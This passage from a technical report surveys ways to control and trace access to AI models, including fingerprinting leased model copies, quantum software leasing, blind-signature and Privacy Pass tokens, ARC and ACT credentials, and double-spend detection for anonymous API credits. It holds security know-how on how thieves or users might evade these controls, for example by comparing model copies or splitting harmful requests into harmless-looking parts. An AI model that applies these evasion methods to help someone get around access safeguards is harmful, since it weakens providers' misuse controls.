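|---|---|---|
| 2 | 99.9% | 1.7% |
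| 5 | 95% | About 1 in 700,000 |
| 10 | 24% | Less than 1 in 10^14 |

The false-positive rate rises with the number of customers, because the developer compares the suspicious model with every customer's list. With 200 customers and a threshold of two, an unrelated model would probably reach the threshold for at least one list by chance. With a threshold of five, the chance is about 1 in 3,600. These figures illustrate the method and don't measure how well it works against a skilled thief.

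A thief with two customers' copies could ask both the same question and publish an answer only when they agree, which would hide fingerprints that differ between customers. Two dishonest customers could also compare the weights of their copies to look for the differences. Even a correct match identifies only the copy that leaked, because the customer may have leaked it on purpose or a burglar may have stolen it.

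Tracing a leak to a customer lets the developer sue or stop renewing that customer's other leases, but the leaked weights keep working. If the thief runs them only on a private network, the developer can't query the model and may never discover the leak.

### Leasing software as a quantum state

All these methods fail once the holder has a readable copy, because anyone can duplicate ordinary data. In *Secure Software Leasing*, Ananth and La Placa (2020) use quantum states, which nobody can copy perfectly, to design software that a customer can use for a while and then verifiably return.

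In this scheme, the issuer, called the lessor, generates a secret key, uses it to turn an ordinary program *C* into a quantum state, and sends the state to the customer, called the lessee. The lessee can run *C* on any input with a standard procedure called Run. When the lease ends, the lessee returns the state, and the lessor uses the key to check that the state is valid.

The security guarantee is that if the returned state passes the check, the lessee can't have kept another state that computes *C* with Run. A stronger version, for leases with no end date, guarantees that the lessee can't turn one leased state into two that both work with Run.

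The restriction to Run makes this weaker than full copy-protection, which would prevent any second working copy. Ananth and La Placa use the example of Microsoft Office: a pirated copy that won't run on Windows does little harm to Microsoft's sales. A developer worried about misuse of an AI model would need stronger protection, because a thief would be willing to run the model with different software.

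The construction covers only a narrow class of programs that answer yes or no. Each program, such as a simple password checker, performs a computation on its input and answers yes only if the result equals a hidden value. The programs must also be evasive, meaning that someone who can only try inputs has no practical way to find one that gives a yes. The security proof relies on several unproven cryptographic assumptions, and a trusted party must generate some shared data at the start.

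Ananth and La Placa also prove that no scheme can lease every program, even excluding those that a user can reconstruct from their answers, which are pointless to lease. Under assumptions about the security of certain kinds of encryption, there are programs that nobody can learn from their answers alone, but that anyone with an efficient quantum version can convert into ordinary code. A lessee can convert such a program, keep the code and return a state that still passes the check. The result also rules out any scheme that copy-protects every hard-to-learn program, because such a scheme would make leasing them possible.

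Later research has worked within this limit. *Quantum copy-protection of compute-and-compare programs in the quantum random oracle model* (2020) uses a definition of leasing that is closer to full copy-protection, and meets it for the same general kind of yes-or-no program. Its proof assumes an idealised random function that everyone can query. *Secure Software Leasing from Standard Assumptions* (2020) identifies Ananth and La Placa's scheme as the only earlier one that didn't need this idealisation, and looks for schemes based on better-established assumptions.

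None of this protects present-day AI models. Language models are very different from the programs these schemes cover, though the impossibility result does not rule out leasing one. They give useful answers to almost any input, and a user can train another model to imitate those answers. Google forbids its air-gapped customers to use Gemini's output for this purpose. Developers also store weights as ordinary data and run them on ordinary chips, and no existing quantum computer could run models as large as today's.

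Even with suitable hardware, quantum leasing would not let an issuer end access on demand. The lessor can check that a lessee has returned the software, but the scheme does not force the lessee to return it. Ananth and La Placa suggest that the lessor could penalise a customer who keeps a trial version, which requires knowing who the customer is and being able to reach them.

Cryptographers have also studied decryption keys that a holder can verifiably return. Such a key would be much smaller than a model, but it would not be enough by itself in the electricity company's case, because the company could decrypt the weights once, save an ordinary copy and return the key intact.

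## Tokens that do not identify their holder

Identity checks, chip licences and fingerprinted model copies all help an issuer find out who is using a resource, but some holders have good reasons to stay anonymous. A law firm that asks a hosted model about a client's planned merger may not want the provider to be able to collect all its questions in one place. Schlesinger and Katz (2026) also note in *Anonymous Credit Tokens* that records of a customer's usage can help its competitors.

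An anonymous token shows that its holder has permission without showing who the holder is. Removing the name from an ordinary token isn't enough. If the issuer signs serial number 5512 for the law firm on Monday and a verifier receives it on Friday, the issuer and verifier can compare records and identify the firm. The token must also be unlinkable, meaning nobody can tell that two uses, or a use and an issuance, belong to the same holder. This requires the issuer to sign the serial number without seeing it.

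### Blind signatures

A blind signature scheme lets the holder disguise a message, have the issuer sign the disguised version, and then remove the disguise to get an ordinary signature on the original. The best-known version uses RSA, a common signature method. An RSA public key consists of two numbers, *n* and *e*, and the private key is a third number, *d*. All arithmetic is modulo *n*, meaning that only the remainder after division by *n* is kept.

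Take *n* = 33, *e* = 3 and *d* = 7. To sign a message, the issuer raises it to the power 7. To check a signature, the verifier raises it to the power 3 and looks for the original message. Suppose the holder wants a signature on the message 4:

1. The holder picks a secret blinding factor, 2, computes 4 × 2³ = 32, and sends 32 to the issuer.
2. The issuer computes 32⁷, which leaves a remainder of 32, and returns 32. (The blinded message and the blind signature are equal here only because the numbers are so small.)
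3. The holder divides the blinding factor out. Modulo 33, dividing by 2 is the same as multiplying by 17, because 2 × 17 = 34 leaves a remainder of 1. The result is 32 × 17 = 544, which leaves 16.
4. A verifier checks the signature 16 by computing 16³ = 4,096, which leaves 4, the original message.

The method works because the issuer's power of 7 undoes the holder's power of 3, turning 2³ back into 2. The issuer's answer is therefore 2 times the signature on 4, and the holder knows to divide by 2.

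The issuer can't work out the message from the number it signed, because every possible message has some blinding factor that would produce the same number. For example, a holder with the message 5 and the blinding factor 7 would also have sent 32, since 5 × 7³ = 1,715 leaves a remainder of 32. Patton (2026) points out in *Late binding with PQ privacy* that the message's secrecy therefore doesn't depend on any problem being hard to compute, so even unlimited computing power would not reveal which message the holder chose.

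The toy key gives no protection against forgery, because anyone can factor 33 into 3 × 11 and calculate the private key. Real systems use values of *n* with about 600 digits, which nobody can factor with today's computers. They also hash the message before signing it. Without hashing, a holder could multiply the signature 16 by itself modulo 33 to get 25, which is a valid signature on the message 16, even though the issuer never signed that message. With hashing, the forger would need a message whose hash equals such a product, and nobody knows a practical way to find one.

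### Privacy Pass

Privacy Pass is an IETF standard that uses blind signatures to control access to websites. It involves an extra party called the attester, which vouches for the user. The attester here is an organisation, not a chip that signs attestations. Cloudflare's *Anonymous credentials* (2025) describes how a website could use Privacy Pass to limit requests from AI agents. The company that runs the agents would be the attester:

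1. The user logs in to the AI company, which checks that this user has not exceeded a quota, such as 100 tokens an hour.
2. The user's software generates a random 32-byte number, the nullifier. It blinds the nullifier and sends it to the issuer.
3. The issuer signs the blinded number and returns it. The software removes the blinding factor. The token is the nullifier together with its signature.
4. The agent presents the token to a website. The website checks the signature, checks that the nullifier is not on its spent list, adds it to the list and serves the request.

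The website can therefore rely on a per-user limit without learning which user sent a request, but it has to trust the AI company to enforce that limit. Cloudflare argues that the company has a reason to do so, because an issuer could stop trusting an attester that let too many tokens through.

The laboratory with ten sites could use these tokens offline, because each site needs only the issuer's public key and its own spent list. The sites would still not detect copied tokens until midnight, and they could not tell from the matching nullifiers whose token it was. Other designs reveal or penalise a holder who spends a token twice.

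Blind tokens are much harder to revoke because the issuer has never seen their serial numbers. In the original example, it could list the numbers of a stolen batch. A laboratory that kept a copy of its tokens could report the stolen nullifiers, which helps against thieves but not against a laboratory that misuses its own tokens. Otherwise, as Cloudflare notes, a token remains valid for as long as the issuer's public key does. The issuer can retire the key, but that cancels every holder's tokens.

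Changing the key every day would limit the exposure to a day, with the same drawbacks as any other one-day lifetime. The issuer would have to use the same key for all holders, because if it used a separate key for one customer, every verifier could recognise that customer's tokens.

Blind signing also prevents the issuer from checking what the holder writes into a token, such as an expiry date or a permitted model. With plain blind signatures, the issuer therefore needs a different key for each kind of permission. IETF participants have drafted extensions that attach visible data, including an expiry date, to a Privacy Pass token. *Whether to advance the Extensions and Public Metadata drafts* (Chris, 2026) quotes a message in which David Schinazi wrote that Google uses this work in production.

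### Many uses from one credential

A laboratory with 1,000 units needs 1,000 blind signatures from the issuer and a separate token for each use. Engineers at Apple and Cloudflare designed Anonymous Rate-Limited Credentials (ARC), which replaces these with one credential that the holder can present up to a fixed number of times (Yun, Wood and Faz-Hernandez, 2026, *Anonymous Rate-Limited Credentials Cryptography*).

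During issuance, the holder's software picks a secret number *k* and sends the issuer a disguised version of it. The issuer certifies this with its own secret key. For each use, the software takes the next number *i* from a counter that starts at 0. It then computes a tag,

*t* = (*k* + *i*)⁻¹ × *T*,

where *T* is a value that anyone can derive from a public label called the presentation context. The multiplication takes place in a mathematical group in which nobody knows a practical way, with today's computers, to work backwards from *t* to *k* + *i*.

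The software sends the tag with a zero-knowledge proof that the issuer certified *k*, that *i* is below the agreed limit, and that *t* is the correct tag for *k* and *i*. The verifier checks the proof and looks for *t* on its list of spent tags, without learning *k* or *i*. With a limit of 1,000, the holder can produce exactly 1,000 different tags in a given context. Another request would have to reuse a value of *i*, which would produce a tag the verifier has already seen.

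The choice of context determines whether the limit applies to all sites together or to each site separately. If the laboratory's ten sites all use one context, a copied credential produces the same tags everywhere, but disconnected sites can't compare them until midnight. If each site uses its own name as the context, the tags at different sites have no visible connection, and the holder can use the credential 1,000 times at each site, or 10,000 times in total.

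ARC could also reproduce the safer arrangement of 100 units per site. The application sets the limit after issuance, so each site could use its own name as the context and enforce a limit of 100. This protects against copying as well as ten site-specific credentials would, but it needs only one issuance and doesn't identify the holder to the sites. However, as in several other designs, every site needs the issuer's secret key to check the proof.

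### A balance that only the holder knows

Anonymous Credit Tokens (ACT) work more like a prepaid card that the verifier replaces after each purchase. Schlesinger and Katz give the example of a customer who buys 1,000 credits and makes a request that costs 50:

1. The customer's software chooses a random nullifier and sends the issuer a disguised version of it. The issuer signs this together with the number 1,000.
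2. To make the request, the software reveals the nullifier and the price, 50. It proves in zero knowledge that the issuer signed this nullifier together with a balance of at least 50.
3. The service checks the proof and records the nullifier as spent. This makes the old credential useless.
4. The service signs a new credential for the remaining 950 credits. The new credential has a fresh nullifier, and the service sees neither this nullifier nor the balance.

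The proof in step 2 has to rule out overspending without revealing the balance. The software writes the number of credits left in binary and proves that each digit is 0 or 1. For example, 12 is 1100 in binary, or 8 + 4. A negative remainder can't be written this way, so a customer with 30 credits can't produce a proof for spending 50.

The service can also return part of the price. A customer might offer 50 credits for a request whose cost depends on the length of the model's answer. If the answer used only 30, the service could return 20, and the new credential would hold 970. The service would know that this request cost 30 but not how much the customer had left.

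A holder can't use an ACT credential for two requests at the same time, because the second request needs the credential returned by the first. This makes sharing a credential inconvenient, and if there are two copies, only the one that reaches the service first will work. It also means that if the service records the spending but the new credential never arrives, the holder loses the remaining balance unless the service can resend the credential. *Privacy Pass Issuance Protocol for Anonymous Credit Tokens* (Schlesinger and Meunier, 2026) allows services to keep the data needed to resend it, but also to delete that data after a time limit.

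### Revocation by withholding the next credential

With ACT, a service can cut off an anonymous holder. If a request looks like part of an attack, the service keeps the old nullifier on its spent list and does not return a new credential, so the holder immediately loses the remaining balance. The service doesn't need a revocation list and never learns who the holder is.

| | Blind RSA tokens | ARC | ACT |
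|---|---|---|---|
| Uses per issuance | One | A fixed number in each context | Until the balance runs out |
| Parallel use | Yes, with separate tokens | Yes | No |
| Remaining allowance | Unspent tokens | A counter in the holder's software | A hidden number in the credential |
| Ending one holder's access | Not possible without knowing the nullifiers | Not possible in the basic design | The service withholds the next credential |
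| Key needed to verify a use | Issuer's public key | Issuer's secret key | Issuer's secret key in the basic design |

Every use of this method requires contact with a machine that can sign the next credential. If the laboratory gave all ten disconnected sites the secret key, each site could serve its visitors and return their balances without contacting the issuer. But each copy of a stolen credential would start a separate chain of replacements at its site, so the maximum exposure would again be 10,000 units. Until midnight, a refusal at site 3 would end only the chain at that site.

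Even with a permanent connection, the refusal ends only the credential. The issuer doesn't know which customer held it, so it may sell the same customer another one the next day. Excluding the customer for longer requires a blocklist or another method that works without the customer's name.

A service also can't link a request to earlier ones, so it has to decide whether to refuse based on that request alone. Cloudflare warns that this is risky because some attacks become visible only across many requests. For example, someone who wanted help with a harmful project could divide it into 20 harmless-looking questions. An AI company might notice the pattern if all 20 came from one account, but if the requests were unlinkable, it couldn't tell whether they came from one person or 20.

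Cloudflare proposes a partial solution that combines the two designs. A user presents an ARC credential that works only once at each website, and the website gives the user an ACT credential with a starting balance of credits. Suspicious requests use more credits than ordinary ones, which use few or none, so a user who makes many suspicious requests runs out sooner, even though the website cannot link those requests to each other. Each website can cut off a user without affecting the user's access elsewhere.

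Cloudflare also considers a simpler combination, in which each ARC use must come with a Privacy Pass token from the previous use. A website revokes access by not returning the next token, which cuts the user off from every website that accepts the credential. The scheme also prevents users from making requests to several websites at once.

These methods limit what an anonymous user can do, but they don't make the user accountable. IETF's *Anonymous Bot Authentication* (2026), a draft that applies ARC to automated visitors, states that it doesn't support deny lists or audits of a bot's behaviour. OpenAI and Anthropic use both kinds of control in their restricted programmes, so either company would have to change how it supervises users in those programmes to adopt such a scheme there.

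### What each scheme costs

In October 2025, Cloudflare measured four schemes: blind RSA, ARC, ACT and a verifiable oblivious pseudorandom function (VOPRF). In a VOPRF, the issuer uses a secret key to compute a function of a disguised number and proves that it used the right key. The holder removes the disguise, and a verifier with the same secret key can repeat the calculation. Like blind RSA, this produces single-use tokens.

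Cloudflare wrote all four in Go with the CIRCL cryptographic library, but did not name the computer it used. The RSA key had 2,048 bits, and the ARC and ACT credentials each allowed 1,000 uses. The table converts Cloudflare's results to figures for issuing 1,000 uses and for each use.

| Scheme | Server time to issue 1,000 uses | Data exchanged to issue them | Server time per use | Data exchanged per use |
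|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blind RSA | 2,690 ms | 512 KB | 0.04 ms | 300 bytes |
| VOPRF | 99 ms | 64 KB | 0.06 ms | 96 bytes |
| ARC | 1.3 ms | 0.7 KB | 0.74 ms | 288 bytes |
| ACT | 0.25 ms | 0.3 KB | 1.8 ms | 2,008 bytes |

ARC and ACT take far less work to issue because the issuer signs once instead of 1,000 times, but each use takes more work because it needs a zero-knowledge proof. The holder's software also has to do more, taking 0.7 milliseconds per use for ARC and 2.2 milliseconds for ACT.

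Cloudflare concludes that issuing and verifying a single-use token takes a server less computation than verifying an ARC or ACT presentation. Its figures support this for VOPRF but not for blind RSA. If a holder makes all 1,000 permitted uses, the server needs about 0.16 seconds in total with VOPRF, 0.74 with ARC, 1.8 with ACT and 2.7 with blind RSA. If the holder makes fewer than about 140 of those uses, ARC takes less server time than VOPRF, because the VOPRF issuer has prepared hundreds of tokens that the holder never uses.

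The tested version of ARC also had smaller presentations than the later design because it lacked the proof that the hidden counter is below the limit. Yun and colleagues included this proof in their February 2026 version, and by their formula a presentation with a limit of 1,000 takes about 1,650 bytes instead of 288. This removes most of ARC's size advantage over ACT.

For access to large AI models, these differences would rarely be decisive. Checking a credential adds two milliseconds to an answer that takes several seconds to generate. The spent list is also manageable, since a million ACT uses take up 32 megabytes at 32 bytes per nullifier.

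### Who is able to check a token

A blind RSA token is publicly verifiable, so anyone with the issuer's public key can check it. VOPRF, ARC and the basic version of ACT are privately verifiable, so a verifier needs the issuer's secret key, which is also used to create new credentials. Cloudflare says that if it issued privately verifiable credentials, only websites behind its own network could accept them. Schlesinger and Meunier likewise restrict ACT to systems in which one organisation runs both the issuer and the service.

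Verifying credentials with the same secret key that creates them is acceptable for a company that checks every request on its own servers, but dangerous for offline verification. If all ten of the laboratory's sites hold the key, a burglar who extracts it from one site can create credentials for any amount, and all ten sites will accept them. Because the forgeries would look exactly like genuine credentials, the issuer could stop them only by changing the key everywhere, and every honest holder would then need a new credential.

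The issuer could give each site a different key, so that a key stolen from site 3 would allow forgeries only there. The holder would then need ten credentials, and would be anonymous at each site only among that site's users. Keeping the key in tamper-resistant hardware makes it harder to steal, but an attacker who broke the hardware could still create new credentials, not just copy existing ones.

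Public verification lets verifiers check tokens without being able to forge them. Schlesinger and Katz describe a publicly verifiable version of ACT that uses pairings, calculations that let a verifier check a relation between the signature and the public key. Verifying a use requires two pairings at about one millisecond each, which is already more than the 1.8 milliseconds Cloudflare measured for the whole check in the privately verifiable version.

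Public verification doesn't prevent double use, because an offline site still lacks the issuer's list of nullifiers. The site also can't return the remaining balance, because signing a new credential requires the secret key.

Suppose a researcher with 1,000 credits spends 50 at site 3 in the morning. The site could check the proof with the public key and forward it to the issuer at midnight, and the issuer could then send back a credential for 950. Until then, an honest researcher cannot spend the remaining credits. Blind RSA tokens, which are also publicly verifiable, suit this situation better because spending one leaves the researcher's other 999 available.

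### Why the IETF stopped work on ARC

ARC no longer has a clear route to becoming a standard. The Privacy Pass working group adopted it on 22 October 2025, on the condition that a panel of cryptographers would review it, according to IETF's *Anonymous Rate-Limited Credentials* (2025). The group stopped work on ARC on 22 July 2026 because it could not develop an attractive version that would remain unlinkable against quantum computers, according to the IETF's history page for *Privacy Pass Issuance Protocol for Anonymous Rate-Limited Credentials* (Faz Hernandez, Yun and Wood, 2026). The drafts expired in September.

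The weakness is in the tags because, as Patton explains, a sufficiently powerful quantum computer could work backwards from a tag to the sum *k* + *i*. If the limit was 1,000 and the computer recovered 5,003 from one tag and 5,017 from another, both tags could have come from a holder with *k* = 5,000 making uses 3 and 17. Real secrets have about 77 digits, so two unrelated holders would almost never produce sums so close together. An attacker could therefore sort old tags by holder.

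Blind RSA, VOPRF and ACT don't have this problem. A quantum computer could forge their tokens by finding the issuer's secret key, but it could not link old uses to old issuances, because the disguised numbers contain no information about the originals. This matters now because an attacker can record tags today and analyse them later. An issuer can prevent future forgery by changing to a new scheme in time, but it can't withdraw tags that an attacker has already stored. Patton thinks such quantum computers could arrive as early as 2029, and argues that any new system should at least have unlinkability that they can't break.

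In a proposed replacement for ARC's tags, the holder commits to a secret random polynomial during issuance, and each tag is the polynomial's value at a different point. Someone who sees no more tags than the limit allows can't reconstruct the polynomial, however powerful their computer is. But the work grows in proportion to the limit, so the method is impractical for thousands of uses. Patton suggests using it only to start an ACT credential at each website. The design still lacks a complete security analysis.

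ACT is at an earlier stage. Its February 2026 drafts are proposals by individual engineers that the working group has not adopted, and the drafts were set to expire on 17 August 2026. Of the four, Privacy Pass has standardised only blind RSA and VOPRF tokens.

### Anonymous tokens for AI services

Apple uses blind signatures in Private Cloud Compute, the service that handles AI requests too demanding for a customer's iPhone or Mac. Apple's security engineers described the design in June 2024. The device attaches a single-use credential based on RSA blind signatures. The credential shows that the request is authorised without tying it to a particular user. The request travels through a relay run by another company, so Apple's servers don't see the device's network address. The device also encrypts the prompt for servers whose software it has checked, and Apple says those servers delete the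 data after answering.

Private Cloud Compute shows that anonymous tokens can work in an AI service for the general public. The device has to reach Apple's servers to get an answer, so this is not an example of offline verification. The service also handles ordinary requests, such as summarising a message, rather than requests for the specialised cyber capabilities for which OpenAI and Anthropic vet users.

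ACT has not reached this stage. Schlesinger and Meunier list private access to AI models among its uses. According to Schlesinger's slides for an IETF meeting, *Anonymous Credit Tokens Privacy Pass Integration*, Cloudflare and Google are "exploring deployment" of ACT to limit requests from AI agents. Cloudflare has published a demonstration in which an agent receives three credits and spends one each time it fetches a pizzeria's menu. A related proposal for browsers, Private Access Control Tokens, would let account holders use AI search privately, up to a quota, according to the forum post *Cloudflare, Chrome, Firefox developing Next-Gen Privacy Pass*.

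### How a provider can still recognise a user

An unlinkable token prevents linking only through the token itself, but the rest of the request may identify the user just as well. Schlesinger and Katz note that ACT does not hide network data, the time of use, the amount spent, or the context label attached to the credential.

Network data is the most obvious way to link a holder's requests. If a company sends all its requests from one internet address, the provider can group them without looking at the tokens. OpenAI's list of approved addresses for GPT-6 Cyber would let it do this even if the tokens were anonymous. A relay can hide the address, as in Apple's system, but only if the relay's operator doesn't share its records with the provider.

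Timing can connect a use to an issuance. If the issuer signs one credential at 9:00 and a verifier receives one anonymous request at 9:01, both probably involve the same holder. The holder can collect tokens days in advance, or the software can add random delays, but delays make an interactive service less useful. Unusual amounts can also help identify a user. A laboratory that always spends 137 credits at six in the evening will stand out from customers who spend 10 at a time.

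The context label poses a less visible risk because the issuer chooses it. An ACT credential keeps the same label each time the service replaces it, and the service sees the label at every use. If the issuer gave each customer a different label, it could follow a customer through the whole chain of credentials even if the cryptography worked correctly. Schlesinger and Katz therefore require systems that need full unlinkability to use one label for everyone in the same period or service. The holder's software would need a way to compare its label with other people's to check that the issuer follows this rule.

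Prompts to AI services can reveal who holds a token because they contain so much information. The law firm's questions may name its client, quote a draft contract or mention a court date. A programmer may paste in code that exists at only one company. Even without names, a provider could link requests by comparing vocabulary, spelling and recurring subjects. Requests within a conversation are even easier to link, because software often resends earlier messages with each new question. Two requests with different tokens but the same first ten messages obviously belong together.

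Language models may also make such comparisons easier. In July 2026, a privacy research group that meets alongside the IETF discussed using language models to identify anonymous people online at scale, according to minutes published by the IETF (2026).

A user can remove names and start a new conversation for each task, but can't remove the facts the model needs to answer. Apple's design instead tries to restrict which machines can read the prompt and how long they keep it. This protection depends on the servers' hardware and software, not on the token.

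Anonymity depends on how many people could have sent the request. A token that millions of phone owners might hold reveals very little about who sent it. If only five organisations have permission to test power-grid systems with a restricted model, a provider that receives a valid token for that permission knows the sender is one of those five before reading the prompt.

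## Detecting double use after the fact

A token can contain its holder's identity in a form that nobody can read after one use but the issuer can read after two. *Untraceable Electronic Cash* (Chaum, Fiat and Naor, 1990) uses this idea to design digital coins that a shop can accept without calling the bank. Like any offline verifier, the shop can't tell whether someone has already spent a copy elsewhere. Holders who spend each coin only once stay anonymous, but if someone spends a coin at two shops, the bank finds out when both deposit it, and can then trace the holder and claim the money back.

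### Splitting an identity into two halves

Suppose the holder's account number is 42, which is 101010 in binary. The holder's software picks a random string of the same length, 110011. It compares the two digit by digit, writing 0 where they match and 1 where they differ, which gives 011001. Either string on its own could belong to any account. Comparing the two strings in the same way gives back the account number, 101010.

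A coin contains many such pairs, each made with a different random string. Finney, in *Detecting Double Spending*, explains a slightly simplified version of the payment:

1. At withdrawal, the bank blindly signs a number computed from hashes of both halves of every pair.
2. At the shop, the shopkeeper's software picks 0 or 1 at random for each pair. This pattern is called the challenge.
3. The holder reveals the first half of a pair if the challenge is 1 and the second half if it is 0, along with a hash of the other half.
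4. The shop hashes the revealed halves, combines the results and checks them against the bank's signature.
5. The shop later sends the coin, the challenge and the answers to the bank.

If the holder spends a copy at another shop, that shop picks its own challenge. Wherever the two challenges differ, the bank receives both halves of a pair and can compute the account number. With 20 pairs, two random challenges match about one time in a million (1 in 2²⁰), and each extra pair halves that chance.

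Because the bank signs blindly, it also needs a way to check that the coin contains the right account number. The holder prepares 40 blinded pairs, and the bank picks 20 at random for the holder to open. If all 20 contain the right number, the bank signs the other 20 without seeing their contents.

A cheat could put a false number in some of the pairs and hope that the bank doesn't open them. With five false pairs out of 40, the chance of passing inspection is 2.4%. The 15 genuine pairs left in the coin would still identify the cheat unless two challenges matched on all of them, a 1 in 32,768 chance. The combined chance of escaping is about 1 in 1.4 million, slightly lower than with an honestly made coin.

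A dishonest shop could help the holder escape. After paying at one shop, the holder could give a second shop a copy of the exchange, and both shops could then send the bank the same challenge and answers. The bank would know one shop was lying but not which, and it couldn't trace the coin. Chaum and colleagues prevent this by giving each shop a fixed challenge that differs from every other shop's in many positions. The laboratory could do the same with its ten sites. A fixed challenge doesn't reveal repeat spending at the same shop, so each shop must also keep a list of spent coins or add some random digits to its challenge.

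The bank could also frame an honest customer, because it knows the account number and could make up both halves of a pair. To prevent this, the customer adds secret random numbers to each pair and signs hashes of these numbers at withdrawal. The bank sees half of the secrets when it inspects the pairs. To prove double spending, it must produce at least one more, which it can't get from a customer who spent the coin only once.

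### One equation instead of many pairs

Later designs replace the pairs with the equation of a straight line:

*y* = *k* + *a* × *x*.

Here *k* is a secret number that identifies the holder, *a* is a secret number for this token, and *x* is a number that depends on the request. The holder reveals *x* and *y*, which give one point on the line. Anyone with two points on the line can calculate *k*.

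Real systems calculate modulo a prime number with about 77 digits, but 101 is enough for an example. Take *k* = 42 and *a* = 17. If the first request gives *x* = 5, then *y* = 42 + 85 = 127, which leaves a remainder of 26. If the holder uses the same token for a request with *x* = 9, then *y* = 42 + 153 = 195, which leaves 94. An issuer that receives the points (5, 26) and (9, 94) can calculate:

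- *a* = (94 − 26) ÷ (9 − 5) = 68 ÷ 4 = 17
- *k* = 26 − 17 × 5 = −59, which is 42 modulo 101

The point (5, 26) alone would not reveal *k*, because every possible *k* has some *a* that fits the point. For example, *k* = 1 and *a* = 5 also give 26. The value of *x* must not be 0, because *y* would then equal *k*.

The holder must also prove in zero knowledge that they computed *y* with the right equation and a *k* that the system has approved. Otherwise a cheat could send a random *y* each time.

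Rate-Limiting Nullifier (RLN), a system for preventing spam in anonymous networks, uses this construction. To join, a user deposits a stake, and according to RLN's documentation, anyone who learns the user's *k* can take the stake. In Vac's *rln v1* specification, the software computes *a* by hashing *k* with a label for the application and time period. A user therefore gets a new line each period, and sending two messages in one period puts two points on the same line.

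Users also send a nullifier, which is a hash of *a*. Points on the same line have the same nullifier, so a verifier can find them immediately. PSE's *Rate-Limiting Nullifier (RLN)* explains that without nullifiers, the verifier would have to try every combination of points. A million records would have about 500 billion pairs.

Anyone who learns *k* can recompute the user's nullifiers for every past period and look them up in the spent lists, which links all of the user's requests. By contrast, a double-spent basic coin from Chaum and colleagues reveals the account number but doesn't identify the holder's other coins. They also describe a variant in which one double use lets the bank blacklist the coins the holder withdrew with that coin, but its privacy is weaker because it depends on problems being computationally hard.

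*How to Win the Clone Wars* (Camenisch, Hohenberger and colleagues, 2006) uses a related calculation that reveals a cheat's public key but not the private key. The system lets a user authenticate up to *n* times in each period. Each use has a serial number that depends on the period and on a counter from 0 to *n* − 1, so anyone who exceeds the limit has to repeat a serial number. An optional extension traces the cheat's other tokens.

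### Honest retries

A holder may need to send the same request twice for innocent reasons. Suppose a researcher submits a job at site 3 and the connection drops before the site confirms it. The software can't tell whether the site accepted the token, so it tries again. If the retry put a second point on the line, a dropped connection would be enough to expose an honest user.

The usual solution is to compute *x* by hashing the message. An exact retry then produces the same point (*x*, *y*) and the same nullifier, so the site learns nothing new. It can return the original answer without charging for a second job.

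A retry has to match the original message exactly. If the software adds a new timestamp, the hash changes and the two points reveal *k*. The software should therefore save the complete message before sending it and resend the saved copy. Restoring a laptop from yesterday's backup can also reveal *k*, because the restored software may have no record that a token was used and may attach it to a different job.

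Hashing only the message isn't safe for the laboratory, however, because a cheat could submit the same job with the same token at sites 3 and 7, and both would record the same point. The sites would see at midnight that the nullifiers matched, but they couldn't calculate *k*. The hash should therefore include both the site's name and the message. Chakraborti and colleagues' design for cash machines similarly derives the corresponding number partly from the merchant's public key. Once the hash includes the site's name, a researcher whose job stalls because site 3 stops responding must use a new token at site 7 and accept that the old one may be lost.

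Camenisch and colleagues have each verifier choose a random number for every use, so their basic system could expose a holder who retried. They add "glitch protection" for devices that reset and lose their record of what they have sent. The verifier still recognises every reused token, but the holder stays anonymous until the number of repeats exceeds a set limit. The extra computation and storage grow in proportion to that limit.

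An incorrect time can also cause accidental reuse. In their protocol, the holder's software resets its counter to zero whenever the period changes. If the software accepted a dishonest verifier's claim that Tuesday had begun, and then that it was Monday again, it would reuse Monday's tokens. The software should therefore refuse to return to an earlier period.

### Anonymous API credits with a deposit

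Davide Crapis and Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, proposed in 2026 to use RLN to pay for AI models. Crapis and Buterin, in *ZK API Usage Credits*, want a customer to be able to deposit money once and then send thousands of requests that the provider can't link to the customer or to each other. Their design relies on a blockchain registry, so it does have a central ledger. It works as follows:

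1. **Deposit.** The customer picks a secret *k* and pays a deposit *D* into a smart contract, a program on the blockchain that holds money and pays it out under fixed rules. The contract adds a hash of *k* to a public registry.
2. **Ticket index.** The customer's software numbers its requests 0, 1, 2 and so on. For request *i*, it computes *a* by hashing *k* and *i*.
3. **Point and nullifier.** The software hashes the message to get *x*, computes *y* = *k* + *a* × *x*, and hashes *a* to get the nullifier.
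4. **Proof of funds.** It proves in zero knowledge that the registry contains the hash of *k*, that *y* and the nullifier are correct, and that (*i* + 1) × *C* ≤ *D* + *R*. Here *C* is the maximum price of a request and *R* is the total of all refunds so far.
5. **Check.** The provider verifies the proof and looks up the nullifier in its spent list. If the nullifier is new, the provider answers the request.
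6. **Refund.** If the request cost less than *C*, the provider signs a refund for the difference, which the customer can count towards *R* in later proofs.
7. **Penalty.** If the nullifier is on the list with a different *x*, the provider calculates *k* and submits it to the contract to claim the deposit.

Suppose the deposit is $100 and the maximum price is 20 cents per request. Without refunds, the customer can make 500 requests. If each request actually costs 5 cents, the provider refunds 15 cents each time, and the customer can make almost 2,000. The proof shows that the customer has enough money without revealing the ticket index or the total refunds.

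The published steps don't protect the refunds well enough. The proof checks the provider's signature on each refund and adds up the amounts, but the steps don't require it to show that all the refunds are different, so a customer could count one 15-cent refund many times. Crapis and Buterin mention the possibility of including a unique request number in each refund, but this would help only if the proof also ruled out repeats.

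In the online discussion of *ZK API Usage Credits*, one participant suggested replacing refunds with fixed prices for a few answer sizes, at an estimated extra cost of 20% to 40%. Another later put the extra cost at about 100 times for their own use. They have to set aside more than $5 for a request that costs a cent on average, because nobody knows in advance how long a model will work on a problem.

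A more basic problem with the penalty also came up in the discussion. A customer could make nine requests, deliberately reuse a ticket, and submit their own *k* to recover the deposit before the provider collects its payment. One participant suggested locking the money for a time after a penalty so the provider could still claim its payment.

The deposit also weakens the customer's privacy. It is a public transaction, so observers can see which blockchain address paid for private AI access, and an exchange may know who owns that address. A request made soon after a deposit is also easy to link to it, a problem shared by other anonymous tokens.

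A developer has posted a demonstration that implements most of the proposal but leaves out the rate limits and the anonymous penalties, so it is not evidence that detecting double use works in practice. If one provider keeps a single spent list online, it can refuse a repeated nullifier, and the penalty only adds deterrence. The penalty matters more when several providers, or several disconnected sites, keep separate lists.

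### Replacing the blockchain with an issuer's signature

Most of this protocol would work without a blockchain. The laboratory could pay the issuer directly, give its real name and register a hash of *k*. The laboratory would then give a zero-knowledge proof that the *k* to be signed matched the registered hash, and the issuer would sign *k* and a limit of 1,000 units without seeing *k*. If two uses later revealed *k*, the issuer could hash it and look up the laboratory's name.

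| Part of the protocol | With a blockchain registry | With an issuer's signature |
|---|---|---|
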